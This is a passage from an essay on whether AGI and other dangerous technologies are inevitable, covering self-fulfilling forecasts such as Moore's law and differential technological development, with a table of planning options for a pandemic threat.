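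Lovely went further in The Guardian in July 2025, arguing that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, is not inevitable. He says that technology results from deliberate choices, which people make under powerful pressures, and that people have shaped those pressures before. His case depends on that history, because people's choices can produce a result that none of them controls, as with the price of flour. Lovely is replying to Sam Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible", which deliberately echoed the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. He is also replying to effective accelerationists, a Silicon Valley movement whose members say that AGI follows from the second law of thermodynamics. That law also held during the many thousands of years when people invented very little, so it can't be a sufficient explanation.

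Keep the Future Human, an online essay, calls the supposed inevitability of AGI "a choice masquerading as fate". It proposes worldwide limits that would hold AI's general ability at about human level while companies continued to build useful tools.

### Whether hastening automation is the only choice

Barnett and colleagues think no such compromise can last. A vacuum cleaner still needs a person to use it in each room, but a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once, with no human cleaners. They expect the same to happen in almost every job, so they think the only choice is whether to hasten full automation or leave it to others.

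This conclusion wouldn't follow even if automation were certain. The cleaning example explains why companies would want robots, but not when governments would allow them or what tests the robots would have to pass. Since Barnett and colleagues allow for delay, slowing automation is a third choice. People could also decide which safeguards to build first and how to share the income.

Inevitability is not a reason to hasten something. Residents who know that a flood will reach their town use the time to build a wall. People have a reason to hasten automation if it would be wonderful, whether or not it is inevitable. If it would be dangerous, its inevitability is a reason to prepare, and perhaps to delay it until they have. The case for hastening automation therefore depends on the separate argument that its benefits would far exceed its harms, and so partly on how speed affects the total risk.

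Replaceability also weakens their invitation to help. If a sixth team joined the five in the example, the average wait would fall from two years to 20 months. Someone who thinks bringing automation forward by four months is worth devoting a career to should also take a six-month delay seriously.

### Forecasts that help to cause what they predict

Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen observed that when influential people believe that technology drives history, their belief has consequences even if it is false. *Technology and Society* uses their remark to introduce an essay on AI. For example, people may invest or arm themselves because they expect a particular future.

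Moore's law began in 1965, when Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for another decade. In 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling about every two years. By the 1990s the industry was using his forecast as a target. Chipmakers published joint roadmaps that set out how small the parts of a chip should be in future years and which problems engineers had to solve first.

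The roadmaps helped because chipmaking depends on many companies being ready at the same time. A company that makes the machines for printing circuits needs years to develop a new one, and it can't easily justify the cost unless it expects its customers to want the machine by then. A chipmaker that planned for slower progress would expect to lose customers to its rivals. So the companies spent what they thought they needed to stay on schedule, which helps explain the 18-fold increase in researchers that Bloom and his co-authors found. Physics still limited the pace, however. No roadmap could have made transistor counts double every week, because engineers had to keep finding ways to make transistors smaller.

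It can be hard to tell a forecast that causes events from one that is merely correct. On his blog, The Technium, Kevin Kelly discusses a trend curve that pointed to a Moon landing decades before enthusiasts such as Arthur C. Clarke expected one. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, in line with the curve, and Americans landed on the Moon twelve years later. Kelly asks whether the curve was a self-fulfilling prophecy or revealed a deeper trend. Soviet engineers almost certainly weren't following an American chart, which counts against the first explanation. But the Moon landing also depended on a president's decision to fund Apollo, which counts against the idea that the trend would have continued regardless of what anyone chose.

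Donald MacKenzie (1993) studied how guidance changed across successive ballistic missiles. The missiles became steadily more accurate for decades, but this depended on people's decisions. A nuclear missile needs great accuracy if it is aimed at an underground missile silo, but not if it is aimed at a city. American officials had to decide that they wanted to threaten silos, and engineers who believed in better guidance had to persuade them to pay for it. Airlines used related instruments for navigation, but once these were accurate enough, the airlines cared more about reliability and lower costs. The physics was the same for both, so the difference between the two trends is good evidence that demand influenced them.

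Fear of a rival can have the same effect. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that physicists might soon make extremely powerful bombs from uranium, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czechoslovak mines. The letter helped start the American bomb programme. As Technology and Society's essay recounts, Germany never made a sustained effort to build a bomb, and Einstein came to regret signing. Roosevelt couldn't have known this in 1939, so the warning may have been reasonable, but it helped produce the kind of weapon it warned about.

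Forecasts matter most when each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In Grace's game, with a 50% chance of disaster, two governments that both believe a race is inevitable will both race, making the forecast come true, while two that expect restraint will both hold back. This gives forecasters a reason to say what would have to change for the race not to happen. It doesn't justify publishing comforting forecasts, because a government that wrongly expects restraint does worst.

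### Getting the protection first

A planner who can't prevent a dangerous technology can still try to get a defence ready first through differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002.

Suppose a dangerous technology needs 1,000 researcher-years of work and has 100 researchers, so it will arrive in ten years. A protective technology needs 120 researcher-years and has ten researchers, so it will arrive in twelve. People would then face the danger without protection for two years. If five researchers move from the dangerous project to the protective one, the protective technology arrives first, in eight years, and the dangerous one arrives in about ten and a half. The total amount of research is the same, and people still invent both technologies.

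The move works because the protective field is small. Moving five people takes only a twentieth of the dangerous project's staff but enlarges the protective project by half. Even if a rival immediately replaced all five on the dangerous project, protection would arrive two years before the danger. The possibility of replacing them therefore weakens this plan much less than it weakens a plan to slow the dangerous technology by withdrawing from it.

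As in Drago's argument, the plan can work even if somebody is certain to build the dangerous technology eventually, as long as people can choose to build the defense first. Engineers can improve the air filters in public buildings before anyone creates a new virus, but researchers may not be able to make a vaccine against a particular engineered virus until they know what it looks like. In that case the danger has to come first, and planners can only shorten the wait for a vaccine, for example by building vaccine factories in advance.

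As one way to slow AI, Grace suggests a version of this, moving investment from projects that produce powerful but poorly understood systems to projects that help people understand them. But some research does both. A method that makes AI more reliable also makes it more profitable, which may attract more money to the dangerous work. Some safety research may need advanced systems to study, so it may have to come after them. People also have to deploy protective inventions, since an air filter protects nobody until someone installs it.

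The planner who expects that within ten years a small group will be able to engineer a pandemic virus would therefore act differently under each of the four views.

| View | What she can change | Measures that follow | Cost if the view is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions arrive in a fixed order | How well prepared people are | Stockpile masks, drill hospitals, watch for the last missing prerequisites | She misses a chance to delay the danger or to get protection first |
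| Competition leaves little choice | What rivals gain or lose by going ahead | Negotiate inspections and penalties, develop substitutes, share evidence of the danger | She joins a race with a rival that would have held back, or waits for a treaty when her own government could have acted alone |
| Progress is the sum of human work | How much research people do, and on what | Move staff and money to protection, limit the riskiest experiments, persuade several funders to act together | Rivals hire the staff, the danger arrives on time and the hospitals are unprepared |
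| Technology could have taken other paths | Which design gets an early lead | Fund and buy safer designs, and set standards for them, while the field is young | She pays for a design that loses anyway, or helps a worse one to win |
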